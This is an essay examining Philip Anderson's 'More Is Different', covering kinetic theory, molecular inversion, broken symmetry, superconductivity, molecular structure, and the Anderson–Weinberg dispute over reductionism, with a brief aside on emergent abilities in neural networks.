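# More Is Different: Whether Knowing the Parts Lets Us Predict the Whole

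## What the reductionist hypothesis says and what prediction could mean

*More Is Different* is an essay by the American physicist Philip W. Anderson about how the basic laws of physics relate to the behaviour of large objects. Anderson, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and also held a post at Cambridge, expanded it from a 1967 lecture and published it in the journal *Science* in August 1972. His argument depends on distinguishing two claims that people easily confuse. He accepted the *reductionist hypothesis*, that everything, however large or complex, obeys the same small set of fundamental laws, and thought that nearly all working scientists did too. But he rejected the *constructionist hypothesis*, which adds that one could start from those laws and work out how everything behaves.

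The constructionist hypothesis does not follow from the reductionist hypothesis. Under the reductionist hypothesis, a wave on the sea is an enormous number of water molecules pushing and pulling on one another, and no separate law of waves acts on them. Under the constructionist hypothesis, a physicist who had never seen the sea and knew only the laws for electrons and atomic nuclei could work out that water is a liquid, that wind raises waves on it and that the waves break near a beach.

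Anderson argued that nobody can understand a large collection of particles by "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and he blamed "the twin difficulties of scale and complexity". He did not mean that new fundamental laws take over as things get bigger, in the way that cosmologists need general relativity. He held that ordinary matter obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory throughout. Below, the parts of a system are its *components*, and the large system they make up is the *aggregate*.

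### Laplace and Dirac

Long before 1972, physicists had noticed that knowing a law is different from being able to work out its consequences. In his *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all this information. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace was writing about probability, which people need because their minds, he wrote, will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence. The human mind comes closest in astronomy, where Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and announced roughly when in 1759 it would pass the sun. Laplace thought that the path of an air molecule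 is as strictly determined as a planet's, and that the two seem different only because of human ignorance.

By 1929 physicists had quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. The British physicist Paul Dirac wrote that year that physicists now had all the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry", and that the difficulty was "only" that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". A University of Rochester physics course quotes this passage and the next sentence, in which Dirac called for approximate methods that could explain the main features of complex atomic systems "without too much computation".

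Dirac thought the only difficulty was calculation, while Anderson thought that finding out what large systems do takes research as fundamental as any other. Both positions are compatible with the same laws and equations. They differ over what a scientist who has the equations but not the answer still lacks.

### Five senses of "predictable"

Some of the disagreement lies in the word "predict". A person who asks whether an aggregate is predictable from its components may have any of these in mind:

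- *Determination*: the state and laws of the components fix what the aggregate does, whether or not anyone can work it out.
- *Derivation in principle*: a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could deduce the aggregate's behaviour from the components.
- *Simulation*: someone can compute the aggregate's behaviour by following its components step by step.
- *Shortcut*: some method gives the aggregate's behaviour with much less work than simulation.
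- *Blind prediction*: someone foresees a behaviour of the aggregate before anyone has observed it there.

A box of air shows how they differ. Suppose each molecule is a tiny hard ball that flies straight until it hits another ball or a wall, as in James Clerk Maxwell's *Illustrations of the Dynamical Theory of Gases* (1860).

Determination holds in this box. The positions and velocities of all the balls at one moment, together with the rules of collision, fix everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* has a definition of the same form for the whole world: given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way they go from then on. The entry also contains a warning that Laplace's picture invites readers to confuse determinism with prediction, when for humans and other finite predictors the two are "simply not logically connected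 at all". The balls could follow strict laws and defeat every forecaster. Or they could rebound partly at random, and the pressure on the walls might still be steady enough to forecast. (Quantum laws, on the usual reading, fix only the odds of what happens, so for real molecules determination has to mean fixing the odds.)

To derive the exact paths of the molecules in the box, a reasoner would need exact data on the entire universe. Two balls that meet at a slightly different angle fly apart at a noticeably different angle, and every later collision magnifies the difference. Hammett, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, cites a textbook exercise showing that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe is enough to make the paths of air molecules completely different after about 60 collisions. Maxwell estimated that each molecule collides about eight billion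 times per second, so this takes less than a hundred-millionth of a second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no intelligence that is itself part of a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. Derivation in principle is therefore best taken as a claim about what follows logically from what, rather than about what anyone could calculate.

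People do simulate matter molecule by molecule, and the limits are easy to work out for a box of air. One litre at 0 °C and ordinary pressure holds about 2.7 × 10²² molecules, going by the density in the University of Maryland's *New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann*, a history of the theory of gases. Suo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy*, followed 1.62 trillion atoms, with forces about as accurate as a quantum calculation would give. The litre has some 17 billion times as many molecules as that simulation had atoms. *TweTriS* (2019) simulated 20 trillion atoms, and its program could update 189 billion molecules per second on a supercomputer in Stuttgart. At that speed, advancing the whole litre by a single time step would take about 4,500 years.

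Yet the pressure of the gas takes one line of algebra. Let each unit of volume contain N molecules of mass M, and let v² be the average of their squared speeds. Then the pressure is

p = ⅓ M N v²

A molecule that bounces off the wall pushes it. Faster molecules push harder and hit the wall more often, so the pressure depends on the square of the speed. The factor of one third is there because only one of the three directions of space points at the wall. M times N is the density, and v² stays the same at a fixed temperature, so pressure rises in proportion to density, which is Boyle's law. The distance a molecule travels between collisions drops out of the result, so we can calculate the pressure without tracking the collisions that make the exact paths so hard to compute.

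The shortcut gives the pressure but not the path of any particular molecule. It also needs a premise that does not follow from the rules of collision. Maxwell assumed that after many collisions a molecule's speed in one direction is independent of its speed in the directions at right angles to it, and that all directions are equally likely. This premise describes what a gas is typically like, and someone could accept all of mechanics and still ask for a reason to believe it.

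Experimenters had known Boyle's law for about two centuries, but the same paper contains a blind prediction. It concerns viscosity, a gas's resistance to one layer sliding over another. In Maxwell's model, the drag comes from molecules that move from a faster layer into a slower one, bringing their momentum with them. A denser gas has more of these molecules, but each travels a shorter distance between collisions and so arrives from a layer whose speed is less different. The two effects cancel exactly, so viscosity should not depend on density. Maxwell called this "very startling" and admitted that the only experiment he knew of seemed to contradict it.

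Maxwell then tested the prediction himself, with his wife's help. *On the Viscosity or Internal Friction of Air and Other Gases* (1866) describes how he hung glass disks from a steel wire, let them twist back and forth between fixed plates, and timed how fast the air damped the motion. The viscosity of air was the same at a pressure of half an inch of mercury as at thirty inches, a sixtyfold change in density. According to the University of Maryland history, the contrary evidence came from earlier workers who had analysed their pendulum data assuming that viscosity falls smoothly to zero as a gas thins out.

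Other predictions from the same sort of model failed. If molecules were hard balls, a gas's viscosity would grow with the square root of the absolute temperature, but Maxwell measured growth in direct proportion to the temperature. The Cavendish Laboratory's *Maxwell's experiment on the viscosity of gases* connects this result with a force that repels molecules at a distance. The model also gave the wrong ratio of the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. It predicted 4/3 for balls that are not perfectly round, but experimenters found about 1.4. Physicists did not trace that discrepancy to quantum effects until the twentieth century. In both cases Maxwell had the wrong laws for the components. Wrong laws alone can make a blind prediction fail, so a failure is weak evidence that the aggregate does anything its components do not determine.

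Determination is the weakest of these senses. Derivation in principle implies it, because nobody can deduce from the components something that the components leave open. A faithful simulation is a derivation that somebody has carried out, so it implies both. Requiring a shortcut is stronger still, since there may be no quicker way to get the answer for a system that a computer can follow step by step. However, a shortcut usually lets us answer fewer questions than a simulation would, and it works for the litre of air, where full simulation is hopeless. Blind prediction does not fit on this scale, because it depends on who makes the prediction and when. A team with a perfect simulation may run it only after the experiment, while someone else may foresee what a material will do from experience with a similar one, without thinking about atoms.

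Much of the dispute over Anderson's essay comes from switching between these senses. One writer argues that cells consist of atoms, that physicists know the laws of atoms, and that biology is therefore applied physics. This argument starts from determination and ends with a claim about derivation, or even about shortcuts. Another concludes that the laws of physics do not fix some behaviour because nobody foresaw it, which treats a failed blind prediction as evidence against determination. Anderson denied an "ability" to reconstruct the universe from its laws, so he was not disputing determination, but he did not specify whose ability he meant. He seems to have people and their computers in mind when he calls synthesis "all but impossible", but the obstacle looks more like one of principle when he insists on treating large systems as if they had infinitely many particles.

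### Levels, coarse-graining and effective theories

Maxwell got his results without following a single molecule. He replaced an immense list of velocities with an average, and this is *coarse-graining*: replacing many component variables by a few averaged or grouped ones. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes it as a many-to-one map. For temperature the map takes the speeds of all N molecules to one number,

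T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

where m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed, and the units are chosen to make the formula simple. Countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature, so nobody can recover the arrangement from the thermometer. The last bracket gives the size of the fluctuations. With a hundred molecules they come to a tenth of the value, and temperature is a blurry notion. In a litre of air they are smaller than one part in a hundred billion.

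So the large numbers that rule out simulation also make the average dependable. Scale, which Anderson counted among the difficulties, helps here. Sensitivity to tiny disturbances also affects averages less. In Hammett's example, no amount of flapping by butterflies can make it snow in New York in July, though it may move the rain from the 30th to the 28th.

An *effective theory* uses coarse-grained variables to predict well at its own scale, without the details below. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat, pressure and temperature, is the standard example. Rizi remarks that engineers can build bridges without a course in quantum field theory, and calls effective theories self-contained descriptions rather than shortcuts, a distinction that matters for Anderson's question. Boyle's law gave good predictions to people who had no theory of molecules. It became a prediction *from the components*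 only when Maxwell and several predecessors derived it from particles in motion. A successful effective theory therefore shows that an aggregate is predictable, but leaves open whether anyone could have predicted it from its components.

Scientists call the scales at which such theories work *levels*, each with its own objects and concepts. Anderson arranged the sciences in a ladder, from particle physics through the physics of solids and chemistry to molecular biology and cell biology, with psychology and the social sciences near the top. What each science studies obeys the laws of the science below it. He argued that this does not make the upper science "just applied" lower science, because each step needs new concepts and as much creativity as the step before.

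What appears at a higher level is usually called *emergence*, meaning that the whole depends on its parts but has properties or regularities of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* calls these two features dependence and autonomy. How to define emergence more exactly is "a substantive question in itself", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*. McKenzie (2025), a long review by a physicist also titled *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty but leaves open whether an emergent property must also be unpredictable.

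### Neural networks

The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that set how strongly one unit affects another. Unlike someone studying the molecules in a litre of air, a network's developers have a complete record of the weights and can repeat every step of a computation. Determination and simulation therefore take no extra work, since running the network is the simulation. Even so, developers learn much of what a trained network does by trying it, and the results still surprise them. Rizi compares language models, which are networks trained on text, to a gas, which has a temperature only in bulk. On this account, some skills, such as arithmetic with several digits, appear only once a model is large enough. Developers mostly lack a way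 to work out a network's behaviour from its weights without running it, and a way to foresee what a larger network will do before they train it.

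## Anderson's case from molecules, crystals and superconductors

Anderson wrote his essay to oppose a view about which scientists do fundamental work. He found it in a passage by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who divided twentieth-century science into "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which explains phenomena using known laws. Weisskopf classed high-energy physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. He counted both kinds as basic research, but Anderson had heard a leader in materials science quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter, to persuade the participants that there were few or no such problems and that only extensive science remained. The speaker seemed to equate extensive science with device engineering. Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), in the biographical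 memoir *Philip Warren Anderson*, quote a longtime collaborator who recalled that people equated "real science" with reductionism when the essay appeared.

Anderson did not set out his reply in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. All ordinary matter obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory. These laws have symmetries, meaning that they look the same from different viewpoints, for example in a mirror.
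2. A state that does not change in time has the same symmetry as the laws.
3. A small system that starts in an unsymmetrical state soon moves on to the others, so its behaviour still shows the symmetry.
4. In heavier and larger systems this takes longer, and eventually longer than the age of the universe. The system then stays in a state with less symmetry than its laws, which is *broken symmetry*.
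5. Broken symmetry produces new kinds of behaviour, such as the rigidity of solids. Scientists found these by experiment and intuition, and deducing them from the laws would have been extremely difficult.
6. Chemistry, biology and psychology lie further up the ladder of sciences, and each step up can need a whole new set of concepts.
7. So knowing the fundamental laws does not bring the ability to reconstruct the world from them, and research on large systems is as fundamental as research on the laws.

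The claims about symmetry are checkable physics. How scientists made their discoveries is a matter of history. The extension to biology is an analogy, which Anderson presented as speculation.

### Ammonia and the double well

Chemists draw the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with a slightly negative nitrogen atom at the top and three slightly positive hydrogen atoms at the base. The pyramid has an electric dipole moment because its positive and negative charges are centred in different places. As a graduate student Anderson found this strange, since a professor was teaching him that nothing has a dipole moment. The professor had been careful to say that no *stationary* state has one, meaning a state that does not change in time. The ammonia pyramid does change, because the nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out.

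A plot of the molecule's energy against the nitrogen's height above the hydrogens has two equal valleys, one for each pyramid, and a hill between them for the flat molecule. Physicists call this a double-well potential. A cold molecule has too little energy to climb the hill, but it can still pass from one valley to the other by quantum tunnelling.

Let L and R be the two pyramids, each with energy E₀, and let tunnelling couple them with strength A. The states of definite energy are then

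(L + R)/√2, with energy E₀ − A

(L − R)/√2, with energy E₀ + A

Both are equal mixtures of the two pyramids. The dipole moments of L and R point in opposite directions, so in each mixture they cancel. A molecule that starts out as L is in neither of these states. The probability of finding it as R after a time t is

P = sin²(πνt), with ν = 2A/h

where h is Planck's constant. The molecule goes from L to R and back ν times per second. The measured rate is about 24 billion per second, according to *Tunneling in double-well potentials within Nelson's stochastic mechanics* (2025), slightly below Anderson's round figure of 3 × 10¹⁰.

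Anderson then said that a stationary state must *always* have the symmetry of the laws. This is too strong, but he warned that he was greatly oversimplifying. McKenzie points out that most orbitals of a hydrogen atom are not the same in all directions, though the atom's equations favour no direction. Anderson's statement is correct for the lowest state of ammonia.

### Why some molecules keep their shape

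A standard approximation for the tunnelling rate is

ν ≈ (ν₀/π) e^(−S), with S = (1/ħ) ∫ √(2μ(V − E)) dx

Here ν₀ is the frequency at which the molecule vibrates inside one valley, μ is the mass that has to move, and ħ is h divided by 2π. V − E is the height of the hill above the molecule's energy, and the integral runs from one side of the hill to the other. S therefore grows with the width of the hill and with the square roots of its height and of the mass. Because S is in an exponent, modest changes in any of these change the rate enormously.

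*Trapping effects on the vibration-inversion-rotation motions of an ammonia molecule* (2011) gives a curve for ammonia with a hill of 2,047 cm⁻¹. (The reciprocal centimetre is a unit of energy used in spectroscopy, and 1 cm⁻¹ corresponds to 30 billion cycles per second.) For this curve S is about 6, and the formula gives 26 billion inversions per second. In heavy ammonia, deuterium replaces the hydrogen. The hill is practically unchanged, but the moving mass is 1.7 times as large, so S rises to 8.5 and the rate falls to 1.5 billion. *Theory of the colossal Van-der-Waals binding in soft and hard condensed matter* gives the measured splitting between heavy ammonia's two lowest energies as 0.053 cm⁻¹, which corresponds to 1.6 billion inversions per second. Spectroscopists usually fit such curves to the spectrum of ordinary ammonia, so heavy ammonia is the better test of the formula.

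Anderson's next molecule is phosphine, PH₃, which has phosphorus in place of ammonia's nitrogen. He wrote that it is twice as heavy as ammonia and inverts at one-tenth of the rate. He cited no source for that rate, which is too high by a factor of about a billion. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, computed the quantum motion of the nuclei and found a splitting of 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹ or less, which means at most three inversions per second. McKenzie cites a higher estimate of 10⁻⁸ cm⁻¹, or 300 inversions per second, which is still 80 million times slower than ammonia. Nobody has observed the splitting, though spectroscopists have looked for it since the 1930s.

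Phosphine's greater weight explains little of this. The hydrogens move most while the heavy central atom stays nearly still, so μ is only about a tenth larger than for ammonia. But the hill, at roughly 11,130 cm⁻¹, is more than five times as high. Sousa-Silva and colleagues also calculated the splitting for molecules that are already vibrating and so have energies closer to the top of the hill. With seven quanta of energy in the bending motion, the splitting is 0.0165 cm⁻¹, over a hundred million times its value in the lowest state, although the mass and number of atoms are the same.

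Phosphine supports Anderson's claim that unsymmetrical shapes can last, but it counts against his suggestion that size preserves them. Ammonia and phosphine each have four atoms, yet their inversion rates differ by a factor of nearly ten billion.

Anderson wrote that nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, PF₃, inverting at a measurable rate, but that in theory a molecule prepared in one orientation would invert "in a reasonable time". This also looks too optimistic. Phosphine's rate corresponds to an S of about 29. The moving mass in the trifluoride is about seven times larger, so even with the same energy barrier S would be about 78, and one inversion would take thousands of times the age of the universe.

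### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

The sugar molecule in Anderson's example has about 40 atoms and can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things make only one form, which never turns into the other, either by tunnelling or through heat at normal temperatures. The symmetry laws, he wrote, are "not repealed, but broken". They still hold on average unless living matter produces an imbalance, so a chemist who makes sugar by a reaction near equilibrium gets equal numbers of both forms.

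The German physicist Friedrich Hund noticed in 1927 that a sample of handed molecules should not rotate polarised light if each molecule's lowest state is an equal mixture of left and right, but real samples do. McKenzie explains this by the molecules' surroundings. When tunnelling is very slow, even weak contact with other molecules destroys the mixture, a process called *decoherence*, and each molecule stays in one form. The same thing happens to ammonia in a warm or dense gas, which is why ammonia usually has a definite shape. Tunnelling can be very slow even in molecules with far fewer than forty atoms. Calculations that McKenzie cites put the splitting below 10⁻⁶ cm⁻¹ for H₂S₂, which has four.

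### Crystals

The number of parts matters more in crystals. In a ferroelectric crystal, every repeating cell has a dipole moment, and an electric field can reverse them all. The reversed crystal has the same energy. But according to Anderson, the crystal is so large that no thermal or quantum effect will reverse it in a time comparable to the age of the universe. In the simplest picture, all N cells have to flip together, so the factors e^(−S) for the separate cells multiply to e^(−NS). A cubic millimetre holds about 10¹⁹ cells, so the crystal would never reverse even if each cell could flip easily on its own.

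*On emergence from the perspective of physical science* (Moon and LaRock, 2017) quotes Anderson's 1984 definition of broken symmetry. A system's equations are symmetric but its state is not, because the symmetric state "can become unstable" and the parts form special relationships with one another. For example, the laws for atoms are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal sit at particular points. They have less energy when they keep fixed distances from one another, so a push at one end moves the whole crystal. Anderson attributed both the rigidity of solids and sound waves to this broken symmetry. He also held that physicists must treat such systems as infinitely large to describe the change exactly, an idealisation that has itself been disputed.

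Anderson wrote that a crystal's new symmetry appears "suddenly and unpredictably". A few sentences later he acknowledged that people could have deduced the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century without complicated reasoning. However, they would have relied partly on observation, and not on the laws of atoms.

### Superconductivity

Superconductivity provides the strongest historical evidence for Anderson's case. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all electrical resistance a few degrees above absolute zero. By the late 1920s physicists had quantum mechanics, which in Anderson's judgement gave them every fundamental law they needed to explain this. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it 30 years later, in 1957.

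In their theory, an electron moving through a metal draws the nearby positive ions slightly together, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. This weak attraction is enough for electrons to form pairs. The pairs all share one phase, which is the position of a wave in its cycle. The equations hold for any value of the phase, so a superconductor with one particular value has a broken symmetry. Scattering a single electron no longer slows the current, because the pairs respond together, with what Anderson called a kind of rigidity.

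Experimenters discovered superconductivity before anyone had the laws of quantum mechanics, so physicists did not fail to predict it from those laws. In one respect the case is worse for the constructionist hypothesis than a failed prediction would be, because physicists knew both the laws and the phenomenon and still took three decades to explain one from the other. They also had help from experiments, such as the 1950 finding that heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures, which suggested that the motion of the ions was involved. McKenzie therefore calls the theory an after-the-fact understanding, and says that a prediction in the logical sense would have to start *solely* from the parts and their interactions.

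However, physicists did eventually explain superconductivity, and the explanation needed no new fundamental law. They can now even compute the properties of many superconductors from their atoms. Thirty years of failure shows that the derivation was very hard for the people attempting it, but not that it was impossible.

Prediction became much easier once physicists had the theory. Chandra and colleagues describe how Brian Josephson, a beginning graduate student, attended Anderson's lectures at Cambridge in 1961–62 and after one class showed him a calculation of electron pairs tunnelling. This work led to the prediction that a current can flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier with no voltage across it. Anderson thought Josephson would probably have missed the effect if he hadn't understood broken symmetry. It was a blind prediction from an effective theory, which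 describes a superconductor at a level far above individual electrons and ions.

According to McKenzie, experimenters also discovered most other states of matter, including superfluid helium and quasicrystals, before theorists had predicted them. One exception is Anderson's own prediction that disorder can turn a metal into an insulator. But in every successful prediction McKenzie lists, the theorists worked from a simplified model rather than the full equations for a material of known composition.

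### The challenge to predict ammonia's inversion

Anderson also challenged his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from the laws of quantum mechanics "without going through the stage of using the unsymmetrical pyramidal structure". No stationary state has that structure, yet everyone who explains the inversion starts from it.

He also gave an example from nuclear physics. Until the early 1950s, physicists thought of the atomic nucleus as a featureless ball. Then Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson, among others, realised that it can be shaped like a football or a plate, and that its shape affects its rotational energies. Anderson said that everyday intuition had inspired this idea, which needed no new laws but would have been "extremely difficult" to derive from the old ones. He argued that a handful of particles whirling around each other has no exact shape, and that only an infinite number would.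 A computer would therefore have "two impossible things" to do: work out how an infinite number of particles behave, and apply the answer to a real nucleus, which has a limited number. This argument is weak, because a computer that solved the equations for the actual, finite nucleus would produce the rotational energies directly. The calculation doesn't need the infinite case, though it helps a physicist recognise the energies as those of a rotating football.

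For ammonia, Sousa-Silva and colleagues date the first prediction of the splitting to 1932, two years before experimenters detected it with microwaves. This blind prediction was successful, but it assumed the molecule was a pyramid. Most later calculations use the *Born–Oppenheimer approximation*, which Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927. It relies on nuclei being thousands of times heavier than electrons and therefore much slower. A chemist chooses positions for the nuclei, computes the energy of the electrons around them, and repeats this for many other arrangements. The results form a *potential energy surface*. Finally, the chemist solves the quantum equation for nuclei moving on that surface.

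This procedure derives the pyramid shape rather than assuming it, since the calculated energy is lower for the two pyramids than for the flat molecule. *Theory of the colossal Van-der-Waals binding in soft and hard condensed matter* reports one calculation from computed electron energies that gave a splitting of 0.729 cm⁻¹ for ammonia, compared with a measured value of 0.794 cm⁻¹. However, the chemists decided in advance to study the path from one pyramid to the other.

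Some philosophers think that the approximation assumes the structure it is meant to explain. *Ontological reduction and molecular structure* (Hendry, 2010) is a leading statement of this position, with two main arguments. The first concerns isomers, which are different molecules made of the same atoms. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same nuclei and electrons, so they have the same full quantum equation, and it is hard to see how that equation could yield two structures. The second concerns symmetry. Exact solutions of the full equation should in general be the same in all directions, but molecules are not. Hendry takes molecular structure as evidence of strong emergence, meaning that nobody could deduce the structure from the components even in principle.

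Other critics go further, objecting that the approximation holds the nuclei still at fixed points. A particle with an exact position and exactly zero momentum would violate Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, so chemistry would contradict the physics it is supposed to follow from. Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024), in *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*, show that this is a mistake. The method uses fixed positions only to construct the surface, then gives the nuclei a wavefunction of their own, which cannot violate the principle. It does assume that the nuclei stay roughly in place and have much less kinetic energy than the electrons, but not that they have none. Hendry does not use the uncertainty argument, so refuting it does not affect the points about isomers and symmetry.

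McKenzie answers that isomers share an equation but appear in its solutions as separate peaks in the probability of finding the nuclei in a given arrangement. The peak for a less stable isomer may belong to a state of higher energy. The symmetry problem has a similar answer. A molecule with no preferred orientation can still have preferred distances and angles between its nuclei, and *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (2018) describes how to calculate the probability of each angle from the full wavefunction. Scerri, in *The Born-Oppenheimer and its role in the reduction of chemistry*, also rejects the claim that structure has to be assumed rather than derived.

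Recent calculations have tested the matter by doing without the approximation. Peverati (2026), in *Where does a molecule begin?*, studied one electron with two identical positive particles and varied the mass of the particles. The system gains its first rotating state when each particle is 4.2 times as heavy as the electron, and its first vibrating state at 9.5 times. The Born–Oppenheimer approximation puts these thresholds at 5.5 and 11.1. It is therefore noticeably wrong for such light particles, but rotation and vibration appear without it. (A real proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron.)

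Zhang, Jiang and Guo (September 2026), in *Smart Machine Learning for Solving the Full Electron-Nuclear Schrödinger Equation*, used a neural network to represent the wavefunction of all the electrons and nuclei in ammonia together, and trained it to find the lowest energy. They built in some chemistry, such as orbitals centred on atoms, and assumed that the atoms stay together, but did not assume a pyramid shape. In the solution, the nuclei are equally likely to form either of the two pyramids, and the energy barrier between them is within 2 per cent of the value from an established method.

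A calculation therefore no longer has to start from the pyramid. Zhang and colleagues did not obtain the inversion rate, which depends on the gap between the two lowest states, because they computed only the lowest. They expect that their method can be extended to higher states. Half of Anderson's challenge has therefore been met, and the other half looks like a technical problem.

We cannot calculate from the laws alone which isomer is in a bottle, or whether a particular sugar molecule is left- or right-handed, because that depends on how the molecule formed. But determination by the components and derivation from them always included the components' state as well as their laws, just as an astronomer needs to know where the planets are now. Hendry's isomer argument is strong against the hope of deducing the world from equations without such facts, but much weaker against the claim that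 laws and state together fix the structure.

A deeper disagreement is about why we find molecules with a definite shape when the equations give a mixture of shapes. Franklin and Seifert (2020), in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that this is part of a general puzzle about why quantum measurements have single outcomes. Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, think it is too optimistic to expect that solving the general puzzle would settle the chemical one. McKenzie thinks the puzzle hardly affects most molecules, which have one most probable arrangement, and matters mainly for cases like ammonia and mirror-image forms. The general puzzle arises even for a single particle, so if Franklin and Seifert are right, the difficulty is not really about scale or complexity.

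Hendry (2012) also argues that failing to derive one science from another does not settle whether chemistry is reducible in principle, because the attempt can fail when the mathematics is intractable or the concepts do not match. Anderson's essay does not separate whether a derivation succeeds from whether reduction is possible in principle. The football-shaped nucleus and the long wait for a theory of superconductivity are good evidence that people who know the laws may not see what follows from them. They are poor evidence that these phenomena do not follow from the laws.

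### From crystals to living things

Anderson was most cautious about the higher levels of complexity. After crystals he considered regular matter that carries information, such as DNA, then the regular pulsing in time common in living things, and then the specialisation of parts. He described the last step as piling "speculation on speculation", and left open whether life requires any further breaking of symmetry. He admitted that there may be no useful parallel between the way complexity appears in physics and chemistry and the way it appears in biology and culture. His confidence about the higher sciences rests more on the number of levels than on broken symmetry. He wrote that there are surely more levels between DNA and human behaviour than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics.

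Anderson concluded that the relation between a system and its parts is "intellectually a one-way street". He expected synthesis, working upwards from the parts, to be "all but impossible". Analysis, working downwards from the whole, could be very fruitful, and his example was the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. He therefore rejected the advice that each science should keep to itself. Connections between sciences, he wrote, are often the quickest way to reach another part of one's own science, but they cannot be seen from one science alone.

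## The physicists' dispute over which laws are fundamental

Anderson's best-known opponent was Steven Weinberg, an American particle physicist who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize for helping to unify electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. The biologist Ernst Mayr called Weinberg an "uncompromising reductionist", and Weinberg answered that he was a compromising one. He accepted most of *More Is Different* but denied that research on large systems is fundamental in the way particle physics is. He argued this before committees of the US Congress, with billions of dollars at stake.

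### Weinberg's arrows of explanation

Scientists who find a general truth about nature usually ask why it is true. Weinberg (1987), in *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, observed that the answer lies partly in accidents and partly in other general truths. Explanation therefore has a direction. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and nobody would say the reverse. The direction does not follow the order of discovery, because Kepler came first and Newton worked out the law of gravity from Kepler's results. It does not come from formal logic either, where any two true statements imply each other. Weinberg suspected that it had to do with the greater generality of Newton's laws, but he could not define it exactly.

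*Dreams of a Final Theory*, Weinberg's popular book of 1992, follows a chain of explanations that begins with a piece of chalk. Chalk looks white because it does not absorb any one visible colour more than the others. It absorbs light this way because quantum mechanics allows its molecules only certain energies. Further questions lead to the standard model, the theory of quarks, electrons and all the known forces except gravity, which physicists cannot yet explain in terms of anything deeper. Weinberg claimed that every such chain leads towards the same source, and he thought this might be the greatest scientific discovery of all. It could have turned out otherwise. In the 1920s and 1930s Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger, two founders of quantum mechanics, believed that the known laws of physics were inadequate for understanding life. Weinberg called his view *objective reductionism* because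 it describes "an order inherent in nature itself" and not how scientists should organise their work.

Many of these explanations exist only in principle. Weinberg wrote that chemists cannot work out the behaviour of DNA from quantum mechanics, but have a method that would do it on a big enough computer. Physicists in 1987 had no method for working out the behaviour of the iron nucleus from quarks, even with unlimited computer time. Weinberg was still convinced that the theory of quarks explains nuclei, though he added, "I am not really sure of what we mean by that". He was claiming that chemistry could be derived from quantum mechanics in principle, but for nuclei he had little more than a belief that quarks determine how they behave.

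He made no larger claim about prediction. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, he wrote, it would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. He also thought that solid-state physicists probably knew all the particle physics they needed. A deeper theory can matter without helping anyone to predict. General relativity did little to improve calculations of planetary orbits, apart from resolving one tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but it explained Newton's theory, which had explained so much.

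In a 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books, Weinberg separated two doctrines that people often confuse. *Grand reductionism* traces all scientific laws to a few simple, universal ones. *Petty reductionism* holds that things behave as they do because of their constituents, so a diamond is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Weinberg defended grand reductionism but thought petty reductionism "not worth a fierce defense". Einstein, for example, explained Newton's theory of gravity with a new principle about space and time, not with smaller parts. Among elementary particles, the idea of parts breaks down, because the cloud of other particles around every quark occasionally contains a proton. Weinberg was thus defending the priority of certain laws, not the claim that someone who knows the parts can predict the whole.

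### The word "fundamental"

Anderson wrote in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1987 that the results of particle physics are no more fundamental than Alan Turing's founding of computer science, or Francis Crick and James Watson's discovery of "the secret of life". Weinberg responded to the last phrase. He noted that biologists do not need DNA to explain how traits pass from parent to offspring, and certainly not to explain human behaviour, yet even Anderson felt that DNA lies deeper than the rest of biology. Weinberg thought that particle physics lies deeper than everything else in the same sense.

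In *Fundamental Disputations*, the historian Joseph Martin follows this dispute through half a century of American physics. According to Martin, particle physicists reserved the word "fundamental" for the laws of the smallest constituents. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used it in the 1960s for research with the greatest bearing on the rest of science. In 1972, Anderson called the concepts of solid-state physics fundamental because nobody could realistically derive them from the level below. A discovery can easily be fundamental in one of these senses but not in another.

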